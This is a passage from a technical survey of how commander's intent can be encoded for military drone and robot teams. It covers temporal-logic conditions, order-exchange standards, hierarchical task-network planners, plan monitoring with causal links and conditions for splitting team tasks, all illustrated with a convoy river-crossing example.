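Software can search for a plan that satisfies the formula before anyone moves, and can raise an alarm as soon as the formula becomes false. Dividing the formula among five machines is a separate problem, because somebody has to prove that satisfying all the individual formulas also satisfies the original.

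With this formula the team still films the rubble after 15:00, because watched(bridge) stays true. The obvious repair is to require that the watched crossing is also usable:

> always, from 14:00 to 18:00: (usable(bridge) and watched(bridge)) or (usable(ford) and watched(ford))

Now the formula becomes false the instant the bridge falls, because a drone needs ten minutes to reach the ford. The only way to keep it true through a sudden collapse is to have a drone at each crossing from the start. That may well be a good use of three drones, but the battalion didn't ask for it, and whoever added "usable" may not have noticed the change. A looser version combines the two operators:

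> always, from 14:00 to 18:00: eventually, within 15 minutes, a usable crossing is watched

This allows a gap of up to 15 minutes, enough for the flight plus five minutes to notice the collapse and react.

The clock times also cause trouble. If the convoy finishes at 16:30, the formula keeps the team at the river until 18:00. If six trucks are still waiting at 18:00, it lets the team leave, although the brigade's intent is to keep going. A third operator, "until", solves both problems by ending the watch at an event instead of a set time. The team watches a usable crossing until the last truck is over and the brigade has confirmed that the convoy will not return that night. The standard "until" also requires the event to happen eventually, which the five machines can't guarantee. A variant called "weak until" drops that requirement.

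A formula of this kind also gives poor guidance after it has failed. In ordinary temporal logic a statement is either true or false, and once an "always" statement has been broken, nothing later can make it true. If the gap in the watch reaches 16 minutes, ending it then and never ending it violate the formula equally. Designers therefore have to add a fallback goal or a measure of how badly the team has missed the target, so they need priorities and numbers again.

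### Sending the order as data

Headquarters and the machines also need to interpret an order in the same way. Orders have often been sent as free text, which people can understand but which is too ambiguous for most automation. Researchers developed Battle Management Language as an unambiguous replacement that command systems, simulations and robots could all process. It builds orders and reports from five elements: who, what, when, where and why. In the example order, "who" is the machine team, "what" is to watch, "where" is the north bridge, and "why" is the purpose.

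An order in this language can name a task without describing the method, in keeping with mission command. If a robot has no planning software, the sender may have to break the task into actions the robot can carry out directly.

Early versions took much of their structure from a shared military data model, which fixes the things an order can mention. *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argued that exchanging data through such a model could not express a commander's goals and concept of operations, and proposed a formal grammar instead. A grammar can represent nested intent because it can place one expression inside another. The "why" of the team's task can then contain the battalion's task, which has its own "why".

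C2SIM, the successor to Battle Management Language, is a standard for exchanging information between command systems and simulations. It consists of a core standard and an extension for land operations, both from 2020, according to the *C2SIM Specification* published by the Dutch research organisation TNO. An ontology, a formal list of concepts and how they relate, defines what the messages can contain. Developers convert the ontology into a schema, which software uses to check each message.

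Such a check can catch an order with a missing or garbled field, but not one that has become pointless. "Watch the north bridge" would still pass after the bridge collapsed, unless another program compared the order's "why" with what the drones can see. *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2013) describes how intent, actions and effects relate in a form meant for both people and software, which is part of what that program would need. With those links stored, software could trace the loss of the bridge to the purpose it served.

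### Passing a task down more than once

An order passes through several levels, and each level adds to it. Doherty and Heintz, in *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, define one formal act that every level can repeat:

> Delegate(A, B, task, constraints)

A and B can each be a human or a machine. A gives B a task, which consists of a plan and a goal. B has a lot of freedom if A supplies only a goal and few constraints, and very little if A supplies a sequence of actions and many constraints. The operator can adjust a machine's autonomy by changing what the task specifies.

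Before the act, A must have the goal, believe that B can do the task, and depend on B for it, and B must also believe that it can do the task. Afterwards, B must also have the goal and be committed to the plan, and both must know this. "Believe" is a term from the logic. In the software, a constraint solver determines whether B can do the task by checking that its capabilities, its resources and all the constraints are compatible. For example, a ground vehicle that needs 25 minutes to reach the ford cannot take on a task with a 15-minute limit.

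B can then delegate parts of the task to others and pass the constraints along. Adding a constraint can only remove possible plans, so a level that keeps every constraint it inherited can tighten the limits but not loosen them. This suits a brigade that wants its ban on entering the town to apply to every vehicle. But if several levels in a row add cautious limits, the machines may be left with almost nothing they are allowed to do.

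Doherty and Heintz illustrate the process with drones delivering relief packages to five survivors. The first division of the work would have taken 58 minutes, much longer than the operator expected, so the operator added a 30-minute limit. The existing assignments no longer satisfied the constraints, so the software undid some of them, found a set that worked, and showed it to the operator, who approved it before the mission began. The operator only had to set the time limit and did not have to say which drone should carry which box. In a separate test, the drones had to exchange a great many messages to discover that no valid assignment existed, which matters if a commander sets an impossible deadline and the radio link is weak.

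The definition does not cover two-up intent. When the brigade delegates to the battalion, the battalion acquires the goal of getting 40 trucks across. When the battalion delegates to the machine team, the team acquires the goal of watching the bridge. Delegation, as defined, does not require the battalion to pass on why it wants the bridge watched, so the brigade's purpose can be lost at the second step even if every constraint is passed on.

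### A record that holds both purposes

The remedy is to store the higher purposes as separate fields beside the task. For the machine team, one-up is the battalion and two-up is the brigade.

| Field | Contents at the crossing | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Two drones at the bridge, one in reserve | The machine team, within its limits |
| Task | Watch the north bridge | The battalion |
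| Goal of the task | The battalion has a recent report on a crossing that a loaded truck can use | The battalion |
| One-up purpose | A usable crossing from 14:00 until the last truck is over and the brigade confirms | The battalion commander |
| Two-up purpose | All 40 trucks on the far bank by 18:00, loaded and able to drive on | The brigade commander |
| Priorities | Better late than a truck in the river | The brigade commander |
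| Limits | Stay out of the town | Whoever set the limit; lower levels may add others |

In the last column, only the commander who answers for a purpose may change it. The machine team can read both purposes but edit neither. If it could edit them, its software could make a failure count as a success by lowering the standard, for example by redefining a usable crossing as one with a camera pointed at it. The battalion shouldn't be able to edit the brigade's purpose either, since the two-up field exists partly to expose mistakes in the battalion's version.

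For the same reason, the two-up field should hold the brigade's own wording, with a version number, instead of the battalion's summary. If the brigade decides at 16:00 that medical supplies must cross first, it issues version 2. The team's software can then detect that the battalion wrote its task under version 1 and request confirmation that the task still stands.

Each purpose is best stored both as a sentence that people can understand and argue about and as a condition that software can test. Keeping the two side by side makes it easier for someone to notice when they no longer match.

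### How exact to be

Writing an exact condition exposes disagreements early. Two officers who agree on "usable" may find they mean different things when an engineer asks for the depth in centimetres. Software can also show before the mission that a deadline and a limit are incompatible, which people might otherwise notice only during the mission.

But the software tests only what somebody wrote down. Suppose the engineer defines the ford as usable when the water is less than 70 cm deep and the banks are firm. At 15:20 both are true, but a fallen tree is blocking the track to the ford. No officer would call that crossing usable, yet the battalion's screen shows green. The engineer can add "and the track is clear", but the definition will still miss problems the engineer hasn't foreseen. A wrong condition may be worse than a vague sentence here, because a vague sentence prompts somebody to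 ask what it means.

The harm a faulty condition can do depends on what it controls. If it only triggers a report, a false alarm takes up a minute of the battalion's attention. If it sends the ground vehicles south, it may put them in the convoy's way. Letting software act directly therefore makes sense for narrow, easily measured conditions, such as the boundary around the town or the battery level at which a drone must turn back. Conditions that stand in for a whole purpose, such as "a usable crossing exists", are safer as triggers for a report or a question.

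Commanders can also test a condition before relying on it, for example with situation reports like those in Shattuck's experiment. The staff describe a dozen ways the afternoon might go, the commander says which outcomes she would accept, and an engineer runs the same cases through the formula. Where her answers differ from the formula's results, either the formula is wrong or she has left something out of her intent.

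## Breaking the purpose into subgoals with a hierarchical planner

Once a purpose is in a form that software can test, the software can detect that the battalion has lost its crossing. A hierarchical planner's job is to find actions that would restore a crossing. The standard kind is the hierarchical task network (HTN) planner.

Older planners take a description of the desired end state and accept any sequence of actions that reaches it. An HTN planner accepts only plans it can build from its methods, which are recipes that people wrote in advance. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) explains the difference with a traveller who needs to be in New York and has no driving licence. An older planner might have her take driving lessons so that she can drive there. An HTN method can rule this out by allowing driving only for people who already have a licence. At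 the river, the same kind of rule stops the machine team from planning to rebuild the bridge.

### Tasks, methods and search

A primitive task is one that a machine can carry out directly, such as flying to the ford. It has preconditions, which must hold before the machine starts, and effects, which are the changes the planner predicts. A compound task, such as keeping a crossing usable, is too broad to carry out directly, so the planner needs a method for breaking it into subtasks. A method specifies the subtasks and the conditions for using it, and can also set the order in which the subtasks must happen.

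For the crossing, the battalion's engineers could write two methods:

```
Task: keep a crossing usable

Bridge method
  if   the bridge is standing
  do   watch the bridge
       report on it every ten minutes

Ford method
  if   nobody has reported the ford impassable
  do   survey the ford, then mark a lane, then watch the ford
```

The order matters in the ford method because nobody can mark a safe lane before a survey has found one. In the bridge method, watching and reporting happen at the same time.

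The outline below simplifies the search procedure that Nau, Au and colleagues give in *SHOP2* (2011) for the planner of that name.

```
plan(state, tasks):
    if no tasks are left, return an empty plan
    pick a task that doesn't have to wait for another
    if the task is primitive:
        if its preconditions fail in this state, return failure
        update the state with the task's effects
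        plan the remaining tasks from the new state
        return the task followed by that plan, or failure if there is none
    if the task is compound:
        for each of its methods whose conditions hold in this state:
            replace the task with the method's subtasks
            plan the new list of tasks from the same state
            if that gives a plan, return it
        return failure
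```

After a failure, the search backtracks to the last point where it had another option. This outline backtracks only over the choice of method. SHOP2 also backtracks over which task to start with, so it can fit the steps of one task between the steps of another.

SHOP2 adds steps in the order the machines will carry them out, so it can track the expected state of the world at every point in the search. According to *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011), an account of a 2002 contest between planners, this makes it much easier to include arithmetic and calls to other programs. At the river, the planner could calculate how much charge a drone will have left when it reaches the ford.

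### The crossing before and after 15:00

At 13:45 the battalion runs the planner on the brigade's task of getting the trucks over. Suppose one method splits this into keeping a crossing usable and sending the trucks over it, and the planner tries the ford first. A drone can get there in ten minutes to do the survey, but the ground vehicle needed to mark a lane would take 25 minutes, and the battalion must have a crossing by 14:00. The planner therefore drops the ford method, including the survey it had already added to the plan, and tries the bridge method, which works.

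```
Before 15:00

get 40 trucks over the river
├── keep a crossing usable        (bridge method)
│   ├── watch the bridge
│   └── report every ten minutes
└── send the trucks over the bridge
```

If the planner runs again after the collapse, the bridge method's condition fails and only the ford method is left. The battalion can drop the 14:00 deadline for the lane, because the brigade has said that a late truck still helps the town.

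```
After 15:00, if the planner runs again

get 40 trucks over the river
├── keep a crossing usable        (ford method)
│   ├── survey the ford
│   ├── mark a lane
│   └── watch the ford
└── send the trucks over the ford
```

The method needs the survey because SHOP2 treats anything it can't prove as false. "Nobody has reported the ford impassable" is therefore true even if nobody has been near the ford all day. Without the survey, the method would send trucks into the river with no evidence that they could cross.

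### When every step still works

The second tree appears only if something makes the planner run again, and the collapse of the bridge may not.

A simple program for carrying out a plan checks each step's preconditions before starting it and its effects afterwards. A drone needs a charged battery and a clear view of the site to watch the bridge, and a working radio to report. At 15:01 it has all three, and fresh pictures and ten-minute reports are arriving on time, so the plan passes every check. The team sends 18 more reports between 15:10 and 18:00. Anyone who opens one will see the rubble, but the program's checks don't distinguish these reports from the ones sent before 15:00.

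The bridge method has the condition that the bridge is standing, but SHOP2 requires a method's condition to hold only just before the method's first step. The condition held then, and nothing in the plan requires it to keep holding.

Reece and Tate (1994) describe the general weakness in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*. One step may produce something that another step needs days later. If an accident destroys it before then, a program that checks only preconditions and effects will not detect the loss until the later step is due. At the river, the later step is sending trucks over the bridge. If the next group is due at 15:40, the software loses 40 minutes in which a drone could have surveyed the ford. If the trucks are in a separate plan that the machine team's software can't read, it may never detect the loss.

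### Recording what each step is for

The remedy is to store the plan rationale, a record of which higher goal each step serves. Austin Tate built this into Nonlin, a planner he developed at the University of Edinburgh in the 1970s. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) describes Nonlin's goal structure, a table that listed the conditions each step needed and the steps that brought them about. In a plan for building a house, one entry recorded that step 4 put up the scaffolding needed for step 6. Software could then look up the purpose of step 4, which would be hard to work out from the rest of the plan. Tate expected the table to help with monitoring a plan as well as making one.

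Researchers now usually call such an entry a causal link. It connects a step that brings about a condition to a step that needs it. The bridge plan has at least two:

| Condition | What brings it about | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is standing | True at the start | Sending the trucks over the bridge |
| The battalion has a recent report that the bridge can take a truck | Watching and reporting | Sending the trucks over the bridge |

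When the bridge falls, the condition in the first row becomes false while a later step still needs it. Software can then conclude that the trucks can't cross, and look for steps whose only use was to make the crossing possible. Watching the bridge is one of them, since its only link leads to a step that can't happen. The drone can still watch, but watching no longer serves any goal in the recorded plan.

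The tree alone would not have shown this. Nonlin also stored the broader task that each step came from. "Watch the bridge" came from "keep a crossing usable", and the collapse did not change that. So a system that records only how tasks nest could report at 15:30 that every machine is working on a task that belongs to the brigade's purpose.

Causal links also help when the convoy finishes early. Once the last truck has crossed at 16:30, no remaining step needs reports on the bridge, so the software can release the machines watching it. If the brigade may still send the trucks back that evening, somebody has to include the return journey in the plan, or the software will release the machines too soon.

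The record is weak here because it contains only the purposes someone put into the plan. After the collapse, the lieutenant would leave one drone at the bridge in case trucks were still heading for it. The plan has no step for turning trucks back, so according to its links that drone serves no purpose either. The lack of a recorded purpose is therefore a better reason to ask about a step than to cancel it.

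Reece and Tate's design creates a monitor for every causal link. The monitor starts when the link's condition should exist and expires once the last step that needs the condition is past. If the condition fails while the monitor is active, the software may look for another action that restores it, request a repair from the planner, or abandon the plan if there is no time for either. A lower level need not report a problem it can fix while keeping the higher-level links intact. The U.S. Army gives subordinates similar freedom to fix problems but still wants them reported.

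A monitor reacts only when the software's model of the world is updated. If the drones send pictures of rubble and nothing translates them into "the bridge is not standing", the link stays intact. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) avoided the problem of getting new information from sensors by assuming that it would arrive already in the planner's own terms.

Another way to check a plan is to work backwards from the goal through the remaining steps, collecting whatever must be true now for them to succeed. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) applies this method to plans that leave the order of some steps open. Working back from "40 trucks are over" through "send the trucks over the bridge" gives the condition "the bridge is standing", which is false at 15:01. This test shows directly whether the plan can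 still reach its goal, but causal links are more useful for finding which machines are now free.

Both checks depend on the goal at the top of the plan. If that goal is "watch the north bridge", working backwards from it reveals no error.

### From NOAH to the Pentagon

Tate (1983) traced this family of planners back to NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti built at the research institute SRI. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) introduced the procedural net, a representation of actions that the same programs used to make a plan and to monitor it. NOAH ordered steps only where it had to, but it never reversed a choice. Tate found that this left it unable to solve some simple block-pushing problems. It also protected every effect of a step that served a goal, even if nothing later needed that effect. Nonlin kept its alternatives for later use and protected only the effects that were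 needed later.

In 1990, Wilkins wrote in *Can AI Planners Solve Practical Problems?* that he knew of no earlier planning system that had made a significant difference to a practical problem. He intended his own planner, SIPE-2, to change that, and it became the core of SOCAP, a system for planning military operations in a crisis. SRI demonstrated SOCAP at US Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992.

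Desimone reports in *SOCAP* that the developers found the breakdown into levels matched the way military planners already worked. SOCAP first chose a type of mission, then identified threats, then selected operations and forces, and finally added the movements that would get the forces there. It assembled finished plans of about 100 to 200 actions from 50 to 100 recipes.

SOCAP was much weaker on time. It could represent one action coming strictly before another, but not two that overlapped or had to start together. It also could not merge subgoals, so if several small enemy forces were close together, it assigned a separate unit to each instead of sending one larger unit against them all. The developers had tested it on only one scenario, from a staff college, so the demonstrations showed that such a planner could produce a large military plan but gave little evidence that the plan was good.

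O-Plan, another planner from Edinburgh, made more use of plan rationale. In *Using AI Planning Technology for Army Small Unit Operations*, Tate, Levine and colleagues (2000) describe a prototype for US Army companies operating in towns. They entered objectives from the company's written order and turned the Army's standard procedures into methods. The demonstration was set in a simulated town where a hostile force held the residents. When someone reported a minefield and wire on the route to one building, the software followed the causal links and highlighted the platoon movement that the obstacles would block.

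O-Plan also used the links to filter out information the soldiers didn't need, since sensors might otherwise overwhelm them. For example, they didn't need to hear about a landslide blocking a road that nobody planned to use. Tate and colleagues add that the landslide might become relevant later, and the same could easily happen at the river. Suppose a tree falls across the track to the ford at 14:30. The plan uses the bridge, so the filter withholds the news. Half an hour later, the ford is the only crossing left. The battalion would have wanted to know at 14:30 that it had lost its backup crossing, so its plan should list the ford as a dependency even while the trucks use the bridge.

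SHOP2 was fast, and at the 2002 competition it solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any of the other 13 planners. It owed much of this success to the people who wrote its methods, because a planner with good methods does little searching. The other two planners that relied on hand-written knowledge also solved several hundred more problems than the fully automatic ones. According to *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020), SIFT, a US research company, has used SHOP2 to plan air operations and drone missions, and the planner now has a successor, SHOP3.

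### How hard the search can get

Erol and colleagues showed that, with no restrictions on the methods, the question of whether an HTN problem has a plan is undecidable. No program can answer it correctly in every case, even if the world has only finitely many possible states.

Their proof treats methods as the rules of a grammar. A compound task expands into subtasks much as "sentence" expands into a subject and a verb. They ran two grammars side by side and used the state of the world to make them alternate, so that the second had to repeat each word the first produced. A plan then exists only if the two grammars have a sentence in common, and computer scientists already knew that no program can decide whether they do for every pair of grammars.

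Older planners avoid this problem when the number of states is finite, because they can ignore any plan that returns to a state it has already visited. An HTN planner can't rule out such plans, since a task such as a patrol may require returning to the same place many times.

Restrictions make the question easier to answer. In the table, a variable is a blank in a method that the planner fills in, as in "watch *some crossing*".

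| Restriction | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| The subtasks always have a fixed order | Solvable in exponential time | Solvable in doubly exponential time |
| Each list of subtasks has at most one compound task, which comes last | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| No compound tasks | NP-complete, or polynomial time if the order is also fixed | NP-complete |

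PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and EXPSPACE-complete problems may need exponentially more. A computer can quickly check a proposed plan for an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case.

These are worst cases, and SHOP2's competition results show that good methods can help a planner avoid them. In the first row's case, a thorough search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. The battalion therefore can't wait for the planner to prove that there is no way across. It has to set a time limit and treat the search as failed if it hasn't produced a plan by then.

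Erol and colleagues also show that the question becomes decidable if every method breaks a task only into lower-level tasks, so that no task can contain itself. Military orders mostly work this way already, but the repeated report at the river is an exception. Defining "keep reporting" as "report once, then keep reporting" would break the rule. An author could instead list the 24 reports due between 14:00 and 18:00, but the battalion would then need a new plan if the convoy ran late.

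### Recent robot teams

MutRoSe, a framework for teams of service robots, adds a layer of goals above the task network. In *Mission specification and decomposition for multi-robot systems*, Bernd Gil, Nunes Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) have the mission designer draw a tree in which a goal needs either all of its subgoals or just one. Methods then break the tasks at the bottom of the tree into actions, and each action lists the capabilities a robot must have. The designer doesn't need to know which robots will be available.

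The designer can also choose between a "perform" goal and an "achieve" goal. A perform goal succeeds when the robots have carried out their plan, whether or not it brings about the intended state. An achieve goal succeeds only if a specified condition is true at the end. For example, "watch the bridge" succeeds as a perform goal once the robots finish watching, but as an achieve goal it could require that 40 trucks be over the river.

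Bernd Gil and colleagues modelled four hospital missions, including food deliveries and checks on patients' vital signs. The people who wrote the original mission descriptions confirmed that the models were right. The researchers checked the resulting task breakdowns by hand, found them as expected, and ran two of the missions in simulation.

The number of options was the main limit. On a laptop, the software took 0.6 seconds to break down five food deliveries and about six and a half minutes for ten. With twenty, it ran out of memory. There were three ways to make each delivery, so ten deliveries have 59,049 combinations and twenty about 3.5 billion. The software scaled much better on a mission with fewer choices at the goal level, handling 1,000 collections of dirty dishes in 49 seconds. The researchers suggest planning deliveries in batches of five. Batching is reasonable in a hospital,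 where one delivery barely affects the next, but riskier at a river where all the trucks share one lane.

A system called ICTUS puts the alternatives into the plan. *Hierarchical Plan Execution for Cooperative UxV Missions* describes a simulation in which four ground vehicles and a drone guarded three bridges. One ground vehicle waited at each bridge and the fourth was in reserve. When the drone detected intruders heading for the northern and southern bridges, the reserve vehicle went north and the one at the middle bridge went south. The planner didn't need to run again because the plan already contained a branch for this. Each task also has conditions that start, interrupt, repeat or finish it. A condition such as "interrupt the watch when the bridge is down" would fit easily, but someone would have to think of it before the mission.

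The US Navy has funded work on situations where the team's structure has to change. Charles River Analytics, a US research company, describes HIEROPHANT (Hierarchical Optimized Planning with Heterogeneous Autonomous Network of Tactics) as a tool for fitting autonomous systems into military chains of command. The Office of Naval Research awarded the contract on 4 January 2024 for $2,175,255, according to SAM Daily's *A--Charles River Analytics* (2024). One of its three components reorganises command among the machines without a central controller, another estimates what is happening when communications are poor, and the third updates information about the mission.

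Despite its name, HIEROPHANT may not be an HTN planner, since the company's description mentions neither methods nor task networks. The description also gives no test results. HIEROPHANT concentrates on tracking what each machine can do and whether it is free, which the other two systems largely treat as given. The battalion would need that information before it could send anything to the ford.

### Who writes the methods, and what happens when none fits

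Nau and colleagues compare methods to standard operating procedures, which armies already have in large numbers. The US Army's procedures often describe several ways to do a task and when each works best, so the O-Plan developers could turn them into methods fairly directly, although they needed special tools to find inconsistencies.

Most of the work goes into planning for what might go wrong. Bernd Gil and colleagues quote a robotics practitioner who estimated that setting up an application might take two days for the task and eight for the failures. In the river example, the method for crossing by the bridge takes a minute to write, but if the bridge is down, the team will need a method for crossing at the ford, and somebody has to write that in advance.

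Methods can also be wrong. At an earlier planning competition, the judges disqualified SHOP2's predecessor from two sets of problems because its developers had made mistakes in describing those problems by hand. The developers' proof that SHOP2's search produces correct plans applies only if the methods and actions describe the world correctly.

The officers who saw SOCAP kept asking how they could update its recipes and write new ones. Desimone answered that this would take extensive support, including tests that a new recipe didn't interfere with the old ones. This is a serious limitation for a unit in the field, where the people who discover that a method is wrong can rarely change it. The planner also doesn't check whether the subtasks in a method are enough to achieve its task.

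Suppose that at 15:20 the drone finds the fallen tree across the track to the ford and reports the ford impassable. Neither method applies any longer, so the planner returns a failure. A lieutenant would probably look for a way to clear the tree. The planner can't include this step, even if clearing a track is one of its available actions, because no method for keeping a crossing usable contains that action.

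One response is to let the planner add actions that its methods don't mention. Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, proved that this also makes it decidable whether a plan exists, at least for problems without variables. The planner could then insert "clear the track" before the survey. But it could also insert actions that the people who wrote the methods had left out on purpose, like the driving lessons. Hard limits would have to keep those actions out, as the methods did before. Two of SHOP2's rivals in 2002 already worked roughly this way, using rules about what to avoid instead of methods.

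A more cautious solution is to add a last method that always applies, which keeps one drone at each site and tells the battalion that there is no plan and why. SHOP2 can already print a trace of which methods succeeded and which failed, although its developers meant this for debugging. At 15:20 the planner would report that the bridge is down and a tree is blocking the track to the ford, and the battalion may well have a chainsaw to clear the tree.

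## Checking that the subgoals add up to the purpose

A plan can fall short of its purpose even if nothing unexpected happens. The planner may choose a high-level step that no sequence of actions can carry out, or the machines may achieve every subgoal and still not achieve the purpose. Engineers can check for both faults before the mission, and for some kinds of task they can prove that a plan has neither.

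### Filling in the higher steps

A planner that works from the top down leaves out details at first. If its description of a ford omits the track leading to it, "Open the ford, then send the trucks over it" looks like a good plan. When the planner later finds a fallen tree blocking the track, it has to go back and change the higher step, and the work it has already done on marking a lane is wasted.

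This never happens in a hierarchy with the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang (1994) define in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. In such a hierarchy, if a problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan that works into a detailed one without undoing its higher steps. In one of their examples, a robot has to move to the next room and leave the door closed behind it. The abstract level ignores whether the door is open, so the abstract plan has a single step, going through the door. The planner then adds a step to open the door and another to close it. This always works because the robot can open any door. If some doors were locked, an abstract plan could lead through one of them, and the property would fail.

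Designers can rarely guarantee the property in real planning problems, according to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011). Bacchus and Yang therefore calculated how much work a search takes on average when the planner can fill in a plan at the next level only with probability *p*. They assumed that every plan has *B* possible versions one level down, so the planner can continue from *p* × *B* of them on average.

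| Probability | What happens to false starts | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | There are none | Low |
| *p* below 1/*B* | They die out after a few levels | Low |
| *p* between 1/*B* and 1 | They multiply by about *pB* at each level | High, but falling again as *p* nears 1 |

If *B* is 10 and *p* is 0.5, a bad start can lead to about 125 plans three levels down (5 × 5 × 5) that look promising but are all dead ends. Bacchus and Yang found that *B* is usually so large that *p* seldom falls below 1/*B*, so in practice planning with an unreliable hierarchy tends to be slow.

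Their analysis also suggests designing a hierarchy so that the chance of success rises on the way down. The search is then usually faster because the planner finds most failures early. At the river, this means checking that trucks can reach the ford before working out which vehicle marks the lane. It also helps if the subproblems don't interfere. If two subproblems each have four steps, with three choices at each step, a planner can solve them separately by examining 162 sequences (2 × 3⁴). If they interfere, it may have to examine 6,561 (3⁸).

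### Two drones that both keep the rule

Downward refinement guarantees that somebody can fill in the plan, but not that machines following separate rules will achieve the plan's purpose.

Suppose two of the drones are watching the north bridge. They need to recharge, so an engineer tells each to watch the bridge for all but at most ten minutes of each clock hour. Together they supply at least 100 minutes of watching per hour, which looks generous when only 60 are needed.

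But the two drones took off together with identical batteries, so they run low at the same time. Both leave at 14:50. A new hour begins at 15:00, so they are allowed ten more minutes, and they return at 15:10. The bridge collapses at 15:00 with nobody watching, and the battalion learns about it ten minutes late. Both drones have followed their rule, although the 20-minute gap is longer than even the looser temporal-logic formula allowed.

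Choosing the times at random wouldn't help much. If each drone picks ten minutes at random within each hour, their absences overlap in 36% of hours. Over the four hours from 14:00 to 18:00, the chance of at least one overlap is 83%.

### When a team's task can be split

The team's task is to keep at least one drone watching at all times. Neither drone's rule mentions the other drone, so following the rules, however carefully, will not achieve the task.

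Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, worked out when separate rules are enough. They describe a team's task as an automaton, a diagram of which events may follow which. Each event is either private to one machine or shared between machines. To split the task, an engineer copies the diagram for each machine and erases the events that machine can't detect. The engineer then recombines the copies so that private events happen independently, but machines go through shared events together. The split is valid if the recombined diagram allows the same behaviour as the original.

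The task "drone A returns, then drone B leaves" can't be split between the two drones. A's part would contain only "return" and B's only "leave", and together these parts would also allow B to leave first.

In general, Karimadini and Lin require that if no single machine can decide the order of two events, or choose between them, the result must not matter to the team. The machines' separate copies must also not combine to produce behaviour that the task forbids, or block behaviour that it permits. For two machines, these requirements amount to four conditions, and a task can be split if and only if it meets all four.

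| Condition in words | How it can fail at the crossing | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| If either drone may act next, both must be free to act, in either order | Only one drone should go to the ford, but both go | can(*q*, *e*₁) and can(*q*, *e*₂) ⇒ can(*q*, *e*₁*e*₂) and can(*q*, *e*₂*e*₁) |
| Whatever may follow two private events in one order may follow them in the other | B leaves before A returns | can(*q*, *e*₁*e*₂*s*) ⇔ can(*q*, *e*₂*e*₁*s*) |
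| If two permitted sequences have the same first shared event, A's part of one must fit B's part of the other | A should survey the ford before a handover or B after it, but both do | can(*q*, *s*) and can(*q*, *s*′) ⇒ can(*q*, mix(*s*₁, *s*′₂)) and can(*q*, mix(*s*′₁, *s*₂)) |
| If one event can leave a drone in either of two situations, the same next steps must be possible in both | "Handover" means "recharge" or "go to the ford", depending on something only B can detect | *x* → *x*₁ and *x* → *x*₂ by the same event ⇒ (can(*x*₁, *t*) ⇔ can(*x*₂, *t*)) |

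Here can(*q*, *s*) means that the sequence *s* can happen from state *q*. Event *e*₁ is private to A and *e*₂ is private to B. The parts of *s* that A and B can detect are *s*₁ and *s*₂, respectively, and "mix" covers every way of interleaving two parts. The last row applies to each drone's own copy of the diagram, where *x* is a state in that copy and *t* is any continuation.

### A handover signal

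A task that can't be split between two drones can sometimes be split once they share an event. If the task becomes "A returns, A and B hand over, B leaves", then A's part is "return, then hand over" and B's is "hand over, then leave". Each drone can order its own two events, and together the two orders keep B at the bridge until A is back.

For the whole afternoon, the engineer could replace the rule about ten minutes with this one:

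> One drone has the watch. It stays at the bridge until the other drone is there and has accepted the watch.

One drone has the watch at 14:00, and it is at the bridge. A handover can happen only when both drones are there, so the drone that takes over is at the bridge too. A drone is therefore watching the bridge at every moment. If A recharges from 14:20 to 14:30 and B may not leave until A has accepted the watch, at least one of them will see the bridge fall.

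In the mathematics, a shared event happens to both machines or to neither, but a radio message can get lost. The departing drone should therefore wait until it receives the other drone's acceptance. If the acceptance is lost, both drones stay, which wastes battery but leaves no gap.

The rule also has to be affordable. Shakhatreh, Khreishah and colleagues (2017), in *On The Continuous Coverage Problem for a Swarm of UAVs*, studied drones that may not leave an area until their relief arrives. If drones visit *n* areas in turn before recharging, the number of spare drones *k* must satisfy

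```
k × C / n  ≥  (n + 1) × T + R
```

where *C* is the total time a drone can watch on one charge, *T* is the flight time between stops, and *R* is the recharging time. For the bridge alone, with 50 minutes of watching, two-minute flights and six minutes on the charger, the condition is 50*k* ≥ 10, so one spare is plenty. Finding the smallest fleet for an arbitrary set of areas is NP-complete. In simulations, the researchers' method of sharing spares between nearby areas needed 69% to 94% fewer of them than giving every area its own, depending on battery capacity.

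A fixed timetable is another option, but its guarantee may be weaker. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) describes a rotation of drone teams with enough stages that the teams observe the required share of places in a full cycle. This is suitable for a survey, but it doesn't ensure that a team is watching a particular bridge at 15:00.

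### Tasks that need no coordination

It is simpler still if the machines don't have to coordinate. *Decomposition of Finite LTL Specifications for Efficient Multi-Agent Planning* (Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas, 2016) gives a condition for finding tasks that need no coordination in a mission written in temporal logic. Completing the tasks one after another must satisfy the mission in every order. For two tasks, if the sequence σ₁ completes one and σ₂ completes the other, both σ₁σ₂ and σ₂σ₁ must satisfy the mission.

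Software can find these tasks with a swap test. It takes a sequence that completes the mission and contains nothing unnecessary, cuts it at an intermediate state, and puts the second part first. If the swapped sequence also completes the mission, different robots can do the two parts. One test is enough for each state. To check a proposed list of tasks, the software only has to test each task against all the others combined, so five tasks need five tests instead of one for each of their 120 possible orders.

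The researchers tested this on a simulated hospital. If robots had to visit five rooms in any order, the software could split the mission at all 32 states of its diagram. If the order was fixed, it could split the mission only at the start and the end, so one robot had to do everything. For a tour of the rooms with some extra rules, planning for three robots took about one second. The conventional method, which tracks every combination of the robots' positions, took almost five hours.

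A limit on the whole mission has to go into the task of every machine that could break it. Suppose one drone is to survey the ford and another is to photograph the far bank, and the team must stay out of the town. If only the first drone's task includes the limit, the second can complete its own task by flying over the town.

The relief at the bridge fails the swap test because B must not leave before A returns. The drones have to rely on each other, so somebody has to write down what each may expect of the other.

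### Contracts between machines

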